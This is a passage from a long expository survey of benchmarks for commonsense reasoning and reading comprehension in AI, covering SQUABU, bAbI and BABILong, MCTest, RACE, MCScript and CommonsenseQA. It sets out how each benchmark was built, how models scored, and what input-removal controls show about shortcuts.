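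In 2021, Tafjord and Clark gave their 300 questions to Macaw and three other language models, including GPT-3, and marked the answers by hand. Macaw scored 75 per cent and the others between 57 and 65, and all of them did relatively badly on the commonsense questions. When asked whether Paul the canary had any ancestors alive in 1750, one model answered "Paul". If models in 2021 made mistakes like this, the programs of 2015 would very probably have struggled with most of the test, so the first prediction seems correct.

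Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, had a newer version of GPT-3 continue 80 short passages that set up an everyday problem. By their strict marking, it succeeded on 40, failed on 32 and gave a flawed answer to eight, only slightly better than the 2020 version's 45 per cent success rate. One passage was a variant of Ed's birth, with a mother in Barcelona and a father in Tokyo, and GPT-3 continued that the child was born in an airplane. It did better with a passage in which someone poured a teaspoon of bleach into cranberry juice, continuing that the drinker tasted it, spat it out and poured the rest away. Davis and Marcus ran each passage once, on a setting that makes the output partly random, so a single success or failure doesn't mean much.

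Two of the passages resemble the horse question because they depend on whether lifetimes overlap. One is about a photograph of Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, with Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928. GPT-3 answered that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928, but failed to account for Klimt being dead by then. It did acceptably on the other passage, about a photograph of people whose lives did overlap.

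GPT-4 still handled obvious facts unevenly in 2023. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*, tested one version that could consult the calculating service Wolfram Alpha and another that could write and run code. Asked to list eleven historical events by ending date, the version with code gave every date correctly but put only 14 of the 55 pairs of events in the right order, fewer than a random order would on average. It had sorted the same events almost perfectly by duration.

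The eclipse questions in that set are similar to the astronomy questions in the high-school SQUABU, and GPT-4 did badly on them. There were eight questions with eight options each. One version of GPT-4 got two right and the other got three, and neither used its extra tool. Two consecutive questions ask what an astronaut on the near side of the moon sees during a total lunar eclipse, first looking towards the earth and then towards the sun. The earth is directly in front of the sun then, so the answer to both is the night side of the earth blocking the sun. Both versions got it right for the sun and wrong for the earth.

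Leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly answer the horse question correctly, and probably all 20 questions in SQUABU-Basic. That makes Davis's ten-year forecast about right, though cautious, and nobody has measured when it came true. He noted at the time that he knew of little research on this kind of problem. The improvement seems to have come mostly from training general language models, with no special effort to teach them to reason about time.

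A perfect score on the original SQUABU questions would mean little now, because they have been online since 2015, other researchers have discussed them, and Tafjord and Clark released their 300 questions together with the models' answers and scores. Anyone running SQUABU today should write new questions by the same rules, without reusing the watermelon example and with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They should also test the questions on some ten-year-olds. Davis never did, and he wrote that he was no expert on what to expect from students of different ages.

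## Stories generated by a simulator

A program can produce test questions much faster than Davis could write them. Weston and colleagues used their simulator to generate the questions for the 20 bAbI tasks.

### How the simulator writes a story

The simulator tracks the location of every character and object, along with properties such as size, colour and hunger. It builds a story by choosing actions, often at random, and a few rules keep the story coherent. A character can't drop something they aren't holding, take something another character has, or walk to a place that isn't connected to the current one.

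A story written as commands looks like "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A small grammar turns each command into a sentence and varies the verbs, so "get" may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". *Dyna-bAbI* (2021) explains that the program stores the answer to each question along with its supporting facts, the lines of the story from which a reader can work out the answer.

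The story below comes from the second task. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) used it to examine the internal workings of a trained network. Each row shows a sentence and the state of the world after it. A question mark means the location of a person or object isn't known yet, and a name in brackets is the person holding the object.

| Sentence | Mary | John | Sandra | Daniel | Milk | Football |
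|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mary got the milk there | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? (Mary) | ? |
| 2. John moved to the bedroom | ? | bedroom | ? | ? | ? (Mary) | ? |
| 3. Sandra went back to the kitchen | ? | bedroom | kitchen | ? | ? (Mary) | ? |
| 4. Mary travelled to the hallway | hallway | bedroom | kitchen | ? | hallway (Mary) | ? |
| 5. John got the football there | hallway | bedroom | kitchen | ? | hallway (Mary) | bedroom (John) |
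| 6. John went to the hallway | hallway | hallway | kitchen | ? | hallway (Mary) | hallway (John) |
| 7. John put down the football | hallway | hallway | kitchen | ? | hallway (Mary) | hallway |
| 8. Mary went to the garden | garden | hallway | kitchen | ? | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 9. John went to the kitchen | garden | kitchen | kitchen | ? | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 10. Sandra travelled to the hallway | garden | kitchen | hallway | ? | garden (Mary) | hallway |
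| 11. Daniel went to the hallway | garden | kitchen | hallway | hallway | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 12. Mary discarded the milk | garden | kitchen | hallway | hallway | garden | hallway |

The question is where the milk is, and the answer, supported by lines 8 and 12, is the garden. Line 12 mentions the milk but no place, so the reader has to connect it through Mary to the garden in line 8. A program that answers with the last place in the story will output "hallway".

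Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, wrote the reasoning about carried objects as a formula:

*O*(*t*) = *P*(*H*(*t*), *t*) if someone is holding the object, and *O*(*t* − 1) if nobody is.

Here *O*(*t*) is the object's place after sentence *t*, *H*(*t*) is whoever is holding it, and *P* gives that person's place. A held object is wherever its holder is, and a dropped object stays where it was dropped. Given the correct holders and their places, the formula located every object after every sentence in 1,200 test stories. The second task requires no common sense beyond this formula and the meanings of a few verbs.

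### The twenty tasks and their first results

Each task targets one skill. Weston and colleagues gave every system 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing per task, and counted a task as passed at 95 per cent accuracy, a threshold they called arbitrary. The table gives a sample of each task and the percentage of test questions that each of three of their systems answered correctly.

| Task | Sample | LSTM | Memory network | Extended memory network |
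|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One fact | Where is Mary? | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Two facts | Where is the football John picked up? | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. Three facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 4. Two-way relations | What is the bedroom north of? | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| 5. Three-way relations | Who gave the cake to Fred? | 70 | 83 | 98 |
| 6. Yes or no | Is John in the playground? | 48 | 47 | 100 |
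| 7. Counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| 8. Lists | What is Daniel holding? | 45 | 77 | 91 |
| 9. Negation | Fred has left the office. Is he there? | 64 | 65 | 100 |
| 10. Uncertainty | John is in one of two rooms. Is he in the first? (Maybe) | 44 | 59 | 98 |
| 11. Pronouns | Who is "he"? | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| 12. Joint subjects | Mary and Jeff left together. Where is Jeff? | 74 | 100 | 100 |
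| 13. Plural pronouns | Who are "they"? | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| 14. Time order | Where was Julie before the park? | 27 | 99 | 99 |
| 15. Deduction | Sheep fear wolves. What does Gertrude the sheep fear? | 21 | 74 | 100 |
| 16. Induction | Lily the swan is white. What colour is Greg, another swan? | 23 | 27 | 100 |
| 17. Position | Is the red sphere to the right of the blue square? | 51 | 54 | 65 |
| 18. Size | Will the box fit in the suitcase? | 52 | 57 | 95 |
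| 19. Finding a path | How do you get from the den to the kitchen? | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| 20. Motives | Why did John go to the kitchen? (Hungry) | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The LSTM, a neural network that reads a story word by word, learned only from questions and answers and passed none of the tasks. The memory networks were also given labels marking which lines were the supporting facts during training, but not during the test. The original memory network passed seven tasks and the extended one passed 16. A more traditional system, which used these labels along with language tools trained on other hand-labelled text, passed 11.

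A memory network stores each sentence separately. For the milk question, it first finds the sentence that best matches "Where is the milk?", which should be line 12. It then finds the best match for the question and line 12 together, which should be line 8, and chooses an answer from the two. The original version always took two such steps, so it failed on questions that needed three facts. Letting the model select the number of steps raised its score on that task from 20 to 100 per cent. The original version also ignored word order, so it treated "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" as the same question. Scoring short runs of words fixed this.

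The extended version still failed four tasks. With more training data, it could pass the lists task (5,000 examples) and the counting task (10,000). It failed the position and path-finding tasks even with 10,000 examples, and Weston and colleagues thought these two tasks needed a general search procedure, which none of the systems had.

The LSTM and the memory networks differ in design as well as in training, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the marked lines helped. A later memory network that learned from answers alone is a closer comparison. In the results Henaff and colleagues collected, it failed 11 tasks with 1,000 examples per task, while the extended network with marked lines failed four. The marked lines probably helped a lot, but the relevant sentences in ordinary text aren't marked.

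### How systems came to pass all twenty

The first near-perfect scores came in November 2015 from Lee, He and colleagues, who worked out the reasoning themselves. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015) represents the facts in each story as hand-designed vectors and matrices. They suspected that position and path finding were hard for other systems because these tasks combine several relations, such as "north of" and "west of", whereas most other tasks involve only one. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) gives the scores as 100 per cent on 18 tasks and at least 99.5 on the other two, but cautions against comparing them with the scores of systems that learned. Weston and colleagues had anticipated hand-written solutions and considered them beside the point, since the tasks were meant to test learning.

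Henaff and colleagues reported the first learned system to pass all 20, in December 2016. Their network has a fixed set of memory slots, each with a label (the key) and a content. When it reads a sentence, a gate decides how much to change each slot:

*g* = σ(*s* · *h* + *s* · *w*)

Here *s* represents the sentence, *h* the slot's content and *w* the slot's key, and σ squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. "Mary went to the garden" opens Mary's slot because the sentence matches the key. It can also open the milk's slot, even though it doesn't mention milk, because that slot's content already records that Mary has the milk. This allows the network to learn the rule about carried objects.

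To test whether the network had learned to track where people and objects were, Henaff and colleagues tied each slot to one word and ran the network on the story of Mary's milk. After the story, the milk's slot was closest to "garden" and the football's to "hallway", and the slots for the four people also gave the right locations. The slots for rooms were mostly wrong, probably because none of the task's questions are about who is in a room.

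The network needed favorable conditions to pass all 20 tasks. It trained on 10,000 examples per task, ten times as many as in the original experiments, and Henaff and colleagues ran it ten times on each task and kept the run that did best on separate validation questions. With 1,000 examples per task, it failed 15 tasks. Henaff and colleagues described the 1,000-example version as still an open problem, and it was the version Weston and colleagues had most wanted someone to solve without marked lines.

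Weston and colleagues also wanted one model to handle every task. When the network of Henaff and colleagues learned all 20 together, even its best run got 52 per cent of the induction questions wrong. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) lists six other designs that had passed 18 or 19 tasks after learning all 20 together. According to *MEMO* (2020), the design in *Universal Transformers* (2018) passed all 20 with an average error of 0.29 per cent, while *MEMO*'s own network had an error of 0.21 per cent.

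By 2021, systems with plenty of training data had nearly solved these tasks. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) found that many reading-comprehension systems got perfect scores after training on 9,000 examples. With only 900 examples, two of these systems scored 60 and 42 per cent on the two-fact task.

### What the tasks isolate

The design holds vocabulary and outside knowledge nearly constant, so a score mostly reflects whether a system can keep track of stated facts and combine them. To check this, Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in English with the words shuffled so that no person could read them. A system that learns everything from the training stories should do about equally well on all three versions, while one that relies on knowing English should do worse on the shuffled one.

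The tasks don't separate skills quite as cleanly as intended, because the stories also differ in length. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) gives averages of 6 sentences per story for the one-fact task, 15.5 for two facts and 52 for three. A system that does worse on the three-fact task may be bad at chaining facts or may have trouble with long stories. Weston and colleagues suggested putting the supporting facts closer to the question to separate these explanations, but left that to others. On some tasks, systems also do surprisingly well with the story or the question withheld, as the next section describes.

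Long stories also make it doubtful that people would score 100 per cent. Someone reading 52 sentences about apples and hallways would probably want to take notes. Weston and colleagues thought people could get a perfect score, but didn't test anyone. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) found that people reading more natural stories lose track of things as the situation gets more complicated, and that large enough language models do better than people.

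### What the tasks leave out

The stories leave out much of ordinary language, including long sentences, nested clauses and most of the vocabulary. They also leave out almost everything people know about the objects in them. In the simulator, "discarded" is just another word for "dropped", so milk that Mary discarded in the garden is in the garden. A person might picture her pouring it on the grass or putting the carton in a bin, so knowing about milk is more likely to hurt than to help with this question. Nothing in the stories spills, breaks, melts or spoils, and no character has a false belief about where an object is.

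Davis objects that stories generated by a simulator can't lead to richer models of everyday life, which is also why he decided against having a program generate his easy questions. The simulator's designers had to decide how carrying works before it could print a sentence about Mary and the milk, so a system that learns perfectly from the stories ends up with the rules the designers started with. By contrast, to answer whether you can fold a watermelon, a system has to know something about rind that nobody has built into the test.

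Later work largely supports Davis. Within nine months, Lee and colleagues had written procedures that solved nearly everything, and Liu expressed the main rule of the second task in a one-line formula.

Weston and colleagues' paper contains a reply to Davis, though it doesn't name him. They call the tasks prerequisites because a system that fails them will probably also fail on real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, though one that passes may still be far from full reasoning. They say the tasks should complement real data, and that any method that does well on them should then be shown to work on real data. Henaff and colleagues tried this by having a simplified version of their network fill in missing names in passages from children's books. It got 62 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for the best earlier system.

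bAbI's creators also describe their main goal as finding models that learn to detect and combine patterns in sequences of symbols, and they suggest that the words could even be replaced with bare symbols. That goal is quite far from modelling everyday life, so Davis's objection counts against treating a high bAbI score as evidence of common sense, but not against using the tasks to test tracking.

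### The same stories hidden in long books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) uses the bAbI tasks to test models on long texts. It scatters the sentences of bAbI stories through old books from Project Gutenberg. A model has to find the sentences about Mary and the milk among unrelated prose, keep them in order and answer the question. The released versions range from no added text to 10 million tokens, a token being a word or part of a word.

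BABILong's instructions include the rule about carried objects, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find facts and apply a rule it has been given. It tests common sense even less than bAbI did.

Kuratov and colleagues found that popular models of the time made effective use of only 10 to 20 per cent of the text they could accept. Even with no added text, the median model scored 99 per cent on one-fact questions, 64 on two facts, 38 on three and 28 on counting. Only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85 per cent on two facts. These scores can't fairly be compared with those of the 2016 networks, which trained on thousands of stories, because the newer models had only a few examples in their instructions. But the scores cast doubt on the claim by Weston and colleagues that the tasks are prerequisites for any system meant to converse with people, since by 2024 people were having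 long conversations with models that couldn't reliably say where an object was.

Adding a search step that passed only the most relevant sentences to the model didn't solve the problem. Scores on one-fact questions levelled off at about 60 per cent, and scores on two- and three-fact questions fell below the level of guessing. Kuratov and colleagues give the opening of Mary's story as an example. A search for "Where is the milk?" finds the sentence in which she gets the milk but misses the one in which she walks to the hallway, because that sentence has nothing in common with the question.

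Small networks trained on the tasks did far better. One that updates a memory as it reads handled texts of up to 50 million tokens. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that the small vocabulary makes this easier, since a trained network can learn to spot the few words that mark a bAbI sentence and ignore the rest of the book.

Since then, researchers have mostly used BABILong to compare designs for handling long texts. *Titans* (2025) presents a network that continues to learn as it processes text, and tests it on these stories. *ATLAS* (2025) introduces a successor that matches the Titans network up to a million tokens and stays above 80 per cent accuracy at 10 million, where the Titans network's accuracy drops. *STILL* (2026) gives an 8-billion-parameter model a fixed memory of 256 tokens. On one-fact questions, its accuracy falls from 100 per cent with no added text to 10 per cent at 4,000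 tokens, and the two competing methods do worse.

The most informative recent scores for commercial models come from *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, August 2026), which tested four models on the first three tasks with up to 32,000 tokens of text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 92 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72, Sonnet 4.6 scored 33 and Haiku 4.5 scored 20. In the longest texts, Opus stayed at 95 per cent on questions that need one fact but fell from 90 to 35 per cent on questions that need two, though each of these figures is based on only 20 questions.

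The low scores probably understate the models' ability. Haiku's 20 per cent is barely better than guessing among six rooms, and would put it far behind much older models on an easy task. Arjmandi counted an answer as correct only if its first line matched the expected answer exactly, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong. The Claude models were also limited to 256 tokens of output, while GPT-5.5 had 2,048, including its reasoning.

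Arjmandi also shortened the texts to a quarter of their length in two ways. Cutting the middle, which almost always removed some of the story, lowered GPT-5.5's score to 31 per cent. Cutting only book text, so that the whole story remained, left it at 95 per cent and raised Sonnet's from 33 to 43 per cent. These results suggest that GPT-5.5 was relying on the story and that the surrounding text caused some of the smaller models' errors.

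Liu had Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B read stories from the two- and three-fact tasks, and trained small programs to work out the state of the story's world from the model's internal activity after each sentence. A program that read each object's location directly was right 51.5 per cent of the time. One that read each person's location and who held each object, then applied the rule that a carried object moves with its holder, was right 98.1 per cent of the time.

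Much of the program's accuracy came from carrying over its earlier estimates, so its results don't show that the model keeps a full record of the story. When the program had to find people's places from the activity after a single sentence, without those estimates, it got only 50.9 per cent right. The activity seems to show clearly what has just happened, such as Mary going to the garden, and much less clearly where everyone else still is.

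## Stories written for young readers

People wrote the stories in MCTest, so they contain much of what the bAbI simulator leaves out, such as bullies, birthday parties and animals who order food. Richardson and two colleagues at Microsoft Research paid workers on Mechanical Turk to write short children's stories and questions about them. The dataset has 660 stories, each with four questions, and each question has four options.

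### How workers wrote MCTest

Each worker wrote a story of 150 to 300 words on any subject, as if for a child in grade school. The web page highlighted every word, except names, outside a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old is likely to know, and the worker couldn't submit the story until those words were gone. This kept out politics and technology, so a program would need little specialist knowledge.

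Richardson's team wanted fiction because the answers can't be looked up elsewhere. A search engine can find the Taj Mahal's location on thousands of pages, but what a turtle named James ate in a grocery store appears only in the story, so Aristo's retrieval method would find nothing useful about him.

The workers also had to write at least two questions per story that a reader couldn't answer from any single sentence. This was meant to stop programs from succeeding by word matching alone. The researchers relied on the workers to label these questions.

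The researchers corrected two thirds of the first 160 stories, known as MC160. For the other 500, known as MC500, they accepted only writers who had passed a grammar test. In a small trial, 73 per cent of the stories by untested writers were about animals, compared with 30 per cent of those by writers who had passed. In MC500, if the right answer to a question appeared in the story, at least two of the wrong ones had to appear there too. Otherwise a program could find a dog's name, for example, just by checking which of the four names was in the text.

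Other workers then answered the questions, getting 97.7 per cent right on MC160 and 96.9 per cent on MC500. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy, because for MC500 the researchers had dropped workers who scored below 80 per cent and rechecked questions that many people got wrong.

### What James did after he ordered the fries

James the Turtle is always getting into trouble. One day he goes to the grocery store, pulls all the pudding off the shelves and eats two jars. At a fast food restaurant he orders 15 bags of fries and heads home without paying. His aunt tells him to behave, and after about a month he decides to be a better turtle.

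The last of the four questions is "What did James do after he ordered the fries?" The options are that he went to the grocery store, went home without paying, ate them, or made up his mind to be a better turtle.

Answering the question requires combining two sentences. In the first, James orders the fries, and in the next, "he" doesn't pay and heads home. The reader has to realise that "he" is James and that the second event followed the first. Someone who hadn't read the story would probably choose "ate them", since that is what people usually do with fries. The option about becoming a better turtle is also true in a sense, because James decided that after ordering the fries, so the reader has to understand that "after" here means "next".

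Richardson's simplest program does none of this. For each option, it pools the words of the question and the option, then slides a window of that many words along the story. Each word *w* in the window that is also in the pool adds

IC(*w*) = log(1 + 1/*C*(*w*))

to the score, where *C*(*w*) is how often *w* occurs in the story, so rare words count for more. The option's score is that of its best window, and the program picks the option with the highest score.

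For the question about the fries, the correct option scores less than 3, using natural logarithms. The option about becoming a better turtle scores about 5, because the last sentence of the story contains all of its words, along with "James" and "after". The method also favours long options, which have more words to match and a wider window to find them in.

A second program measures how close the option's words are to the question's words in the story. Together, the two programs answered 66.3 per cent of the MC160 test questions correctly and 56.7 per cent of the MC500 ones, where guessing would get 25 per cent. On MC160, they did much better on questions that the writers had marked as needing one sentence (75.9 per cent) than on those marked as needing several (57.8 per cent). On MC500, the two scores were almost equal, at 57.4 and 56.1 per cent. The rule against giveaways may have made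 the one-sentence questions harder, or the writers' labels may have been unreliable.

### From word matching to near-human scores

Progress was slow at first. The project's web page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists results up to 2016, when the best system got 71.0 per cent on MC500. That was only 11 points above the word-matching programs, which score 59.9 under the page's rules for ties. One neural network on the list did worse than word matching, with 52.9 per cent. MC500 has only 1,200 training questions, too few for a network to learn much from.

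The large gains came from systems that had also been trained on other data. In *MMM*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019) started from RoBERTa, the language model that Aristo also used. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then on MCTest together with RACE, a much larger set of exam questions for teenagers. The resulting model scored 97.1 per cent on MC160 and 95.3 per cent on MC500, within two points of the workers' scores. Much of the improvement came from RACE, since leaving it out lowered the MC160 score from 86.7 to 72.5 per cent in a separate experiment with a smaller model.

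### RACE, a harder set from Chinese schools

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Lai, Xie and colleagues collected them from three public websites, partly because they found MCTest too small for training neural networks. Teachers wrote the questions for pupils learning English as a foreign language. The format is the same as MCTest's, but the passages include news, advertisements and biography as well as stories, and some questions ask for the best title or the author's attitude.

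In one passage, set in an English village about 150 years ago, a young woman named Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays for her. She then explains that she doesn't need the letter, because her fiancé has put signs on the envelope to tell her that he is well and has found work. When asked why Alice returned the letter, a pupil who matches her words will choose the answer that she had no money. The right answer is that she already knew its news, so the pupil has to read on and reinterpret what she said earlier.

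Two workers labelled each of 500 questions sampled from RACE. They judged that 59.2 per cent needed reasoning within or across sentences and 15.8 per cent needed only word matching. The sliding-window program scored 32.2 per cent on RACE and 51.5 per cent on MCTest. Two of the best neural systems of the time scored 43.3 and 44.1 per cent on RACE.

RACE's difficulty probably comes more from teachers' skill at writing tempting wrong answers than from longer and harder passages. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) had workers write questions about passages from seven kinds of source. They found that a passage's source, length and readability did not significantly affect how hard the questions were.

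Lai and colleagues report a "ceiling human performance" of 94.5 per cent on RACE, but this is the share of sampled questions that they judged to be clear and to have a correct answer, not a test score. Workers who answered the questions scored 73.3 per cent overall, with 85.1 per cent on the middle-school exams and 69.4 per cent on the high-school ones, though some of them may have hurried.

### Where story sets stand in 2025 and 2026

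By 2019 there was little room for improvement on MCTest. About 5.5 per cent of RACE's questions are faulty, so a perfect reader who guessed on those would score about 96 per cent. The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on either set, but they would almost certainly score near the highest achievable mark on both.

The nearest evidence comes from other reading tests. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored near-perfectly on every part of a reading-comprehension test, while people averaged 81.7 to 89.8 per cent, depending on the part. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) also reports high accuracy for large models on school test questions, including ones with a passage. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) has 137 questions on the foundations of teaching young children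 to read, but no stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 97.1 per cent of them right and ranked 26th of 119 models. Meta's small Llama-3.2 1B got 27.0 per cent, so tests at this level still separate small models from stronger ones.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) uses MultiRC, a set whose questions draw on several sentences of a paragraph, to compare ways of shortening a text before a model reads it. BABILong similarly put the bAbI stories to a new use.

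### What happens when the passage or the question is missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, pointed out that the creators of many reading sets had never reported how well a system does without the passage or the question. They ran this input-removal control on five sets:

- the bAbI tasks
- the Children's Book Test, which gives 20 sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the 21st
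- news stories from CNN, with a name missing from a summary sentence
- Who-did-What, which pairs two news articles about one event and removes a person's name from one of them
- SQuAD, in which the system answers a question by picking out a stretch of a Wikipedia paragraph

They withheld the question by giving each passage a random question from the set but keeping the original answer. They withheld the passage by replacing it with a random one or, where a system has to pick its answer out of the passage, with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. They then trained existing systems on this altered data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where the score measures how much the system's answer overlaps with the correct one.

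| Set | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| bAbI, two facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| bAbI, three facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI, size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI, motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
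| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Answering the bAbI questions usually requires the story, but often not the question itself. Without the story, the system mostly did no better than guessing. Given only the story, it got at least half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on the three-fact task it did better than when it also had the question. Kaushik and Lipton don't explain why, but the simulator may tend to generate questions about whatever has just changed, as it did with Mary's milk.

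On the size task, the system answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly without the story, probably because the same objects keep turning up and a chocolate is always smaller than a suitcase. The task was meant to test reasoning from stated facts, but these size comparisons are everyday knowledge.

Kaushik and Lipton also gave one system only the last of the 20 sentences in each Children's Book Test passage. On most kinds of missing word, it did about as well as with all 20. But this system was weak, scoring only 22.6 per cent on names even with the whole passage. The stronger system in the table lost 24 points on names without the passage, so it was using the text. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses "partial comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from a small part of the text, and "zero comprehension" for those that need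 only world knowledge.

CNN and SQuAD did best. In the CNN set, placeholders replace all the names, so a system can't use what it knows about a famous person. SQuAD's low score without the passage is partly due to the gibberish, but a more direct check gives a similar figure. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested four small open language models on SQuAD's questions without the passages, and they answered between 2.4 and 5.8 per cent correctly.

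Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a reading comprehension dataset, or a new best score on one, report both controls. They worried that researchers have little reason to do so, since a paper presenting a new dataset may have a better chance of acceptance without unflattering results.

### Do MCTest and RACE test reading?

Kaushik and Lipton did not test MCTest or RACE, but two later studies did, both using the language model BERT. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT normally, then deleted the passages from the test. Its score fell from 87.8 to 32.5 per cent on MCTest and from 68.8 to 41.0 per cent on RACE. If BERT could answer some questions without the passage and guessed at random on the rest, it could answer about one in ten on MCTest and one in five on RACE.

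The difference fits the design of the two sets. Alice's passage is about Sir Rowland Hill and the first postage stamp, and one of its questions asks who thought of using stamps. A pupil who knows some postal history can answer it without reading the passage. Sugawara and colleagues suggest testing systems on fiction to avoid this, as Richardson's team did with MCTest six years earlier. But fiction protects a set only until a model trains on it, and the MCTest stories and answers have been online since 2013.

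For *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT without the passages but included them in the test. BERT scored 38.7 per cent on MC500 and 51.5 per cent on RACE's high-school questions, compared with 69.3 and 64.7 per cent after normal training. These figures are harder to interpret because BERT could still have made some use of the passages during the test.

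Most of the questions in both sets require the text, but not necessarily an understanding of it. When Sugawara and colleagues scrambled the words within each sentence, BERT still got 70.6 per cent on MCTest. They also took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and scrambled all the words of each passage. People judged 30 per cent of these questions answerable, while BERT answered 75 per cent correctly. BERT must have been using patterns that a person wouldn't notice, such as which options share unusual words with the passage.

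Si and colleagues tested BERT by scrambling each question and its wrong answer options into a meaningless string and adding it to the end of the passage. A human reader would ignore the string, but BERT's score on MC500 fell from 69.3 to 31.6 per cent.

A system can answer a fifth of RACE's questions without the passage. This is a property of the benchmark, and the share is probably higher for today's models, which contain far more knowledge than BERT. Nonsense at the end of a story confuses BERT, but only a new experiment could show whether it also confuses a model of 2026. A near-perfect score on MCTest today is fairly good evidence that a model can find and combine facts in a short, simple story, but weak evidence about anything more difficult.

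### MCScript, where the story leaves things out

Readers of MCTest need everyday knowledge only incidentally, for instance to know that heading home means leaving the restaurant. Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) designed *MCScript* to test such knowledge, specifically knowledge of scripts, the stereotyped situations that also came up in the BrainPlay questions. Its 2,119 texts cover 110 ordinary activities, such as taking a shower or borrowing a library book, and its 13,939 questions have two options each.

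In one text, someone buys an oak at a garden store and plants it at home. The question is whether the person dug the hole with a shovel or with bare hands. The text mentions neither the shovel nor the hole, but people know that planting a tree requires digging a hole and that hardly anyone does this with bare hands.

Getting people to write such questions was surprisingly difficult. When the researchers wrote questions with the text in front of them, the questions stayed too close to its wording. When they reused questions from one text for another text about the same activity, most made no sense. They succeeded by showing question writers only the name of an activity. The writers imagined that they had told a child a story about it and wanted to check that the child had understood.

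Other workers then matched MCScript's questions with actual texts. Five people judged whether each question made sense for a text and, if it did, whether the answer was in the text or needed everyday knowledge. By majority vote, 27.4 per cent of the final questions needed everyday knowledge. The rest could be answered from the text, so most of MCScript tests ordinary reading comprehension.

The best system that Ostermann and colleagues tried, a neural network that learns which parts of a text to attend to, correctly answered 75.2 per cent of the questions that need everyday knowledge and 70.9 per cent of the others, though one might expect the first kind to be harder for a program. The researchers attribute the difference to many everyday questions having the same answer in every story about an activity. A network trained on enough stories about planting trees can learn to answer "a shovel"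 without using the text of a new story. Two trained people got 98.2 per cent on the whole test.

The researchers also report that a program picking the option with more words in common with the text scored 41.8 per cent on the text questions and 59.0 per cent on the everyday ones. These scores can't be right as printed, because they match the program's overall score of 54.4 per cent only if they are swapped. The swapped scores also make sense because the researchers deliberately chose correct answers that shared few words with the text, which should hurt the program most when the answer isn't in the text.

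Systems soon did much better. Jin and colleagues' version of RoBERTa got 95.8 per cent in 2019, close to the human score. But the input-removal results are far worse than MCTest's. Si and colleagues found that BERT got 87.7 per cent after normal training, 76.8 after training without the texts, and 72.5 after training on the answer options alone, where guessing would get 50.

We should expect some questions about everyday knowledge to be answerable without the story, though this would be a serious flaw in a reading test. For example, anyone who has taken a shower can say whether one took a few minutes or a few hours. BERT's score after training on the options alone is more worrying, since a person who sees only "a few minutes" and "a few hours" has no way to choose between them. Some of BERT's success must therefore come from patterns in how workers wrote right and wrong answers, rather than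 from knowledge about showers.

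## Everyday questions written by crowd workers

The workers who wrote MCScript's questions never saw the stories they were writing about. Other researchers used no stories and paid online workers to write thousands of everyday questions that stand alone, like those in *Highlights*. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) described Davis's SQUABU as a small handmade test that was hard for programs, and their own work as "similarly well-crafted questions but at a larger scale".

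### Three questions about a river

They started from ConceptNet, because its links gave the workers something to write about and a supply of tempting wrong answers. The work went in five steps:

1. The researchers took ConceptNet's 32 million triples and threw out vague relations, well-studied ones, long or non-English phrases, and pairs of concepts with nearly the same spelling. That left 236,208.
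2. They grouped triples that share a starting concept and a relation into sets of three. One set links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which are all places where one might find a river.
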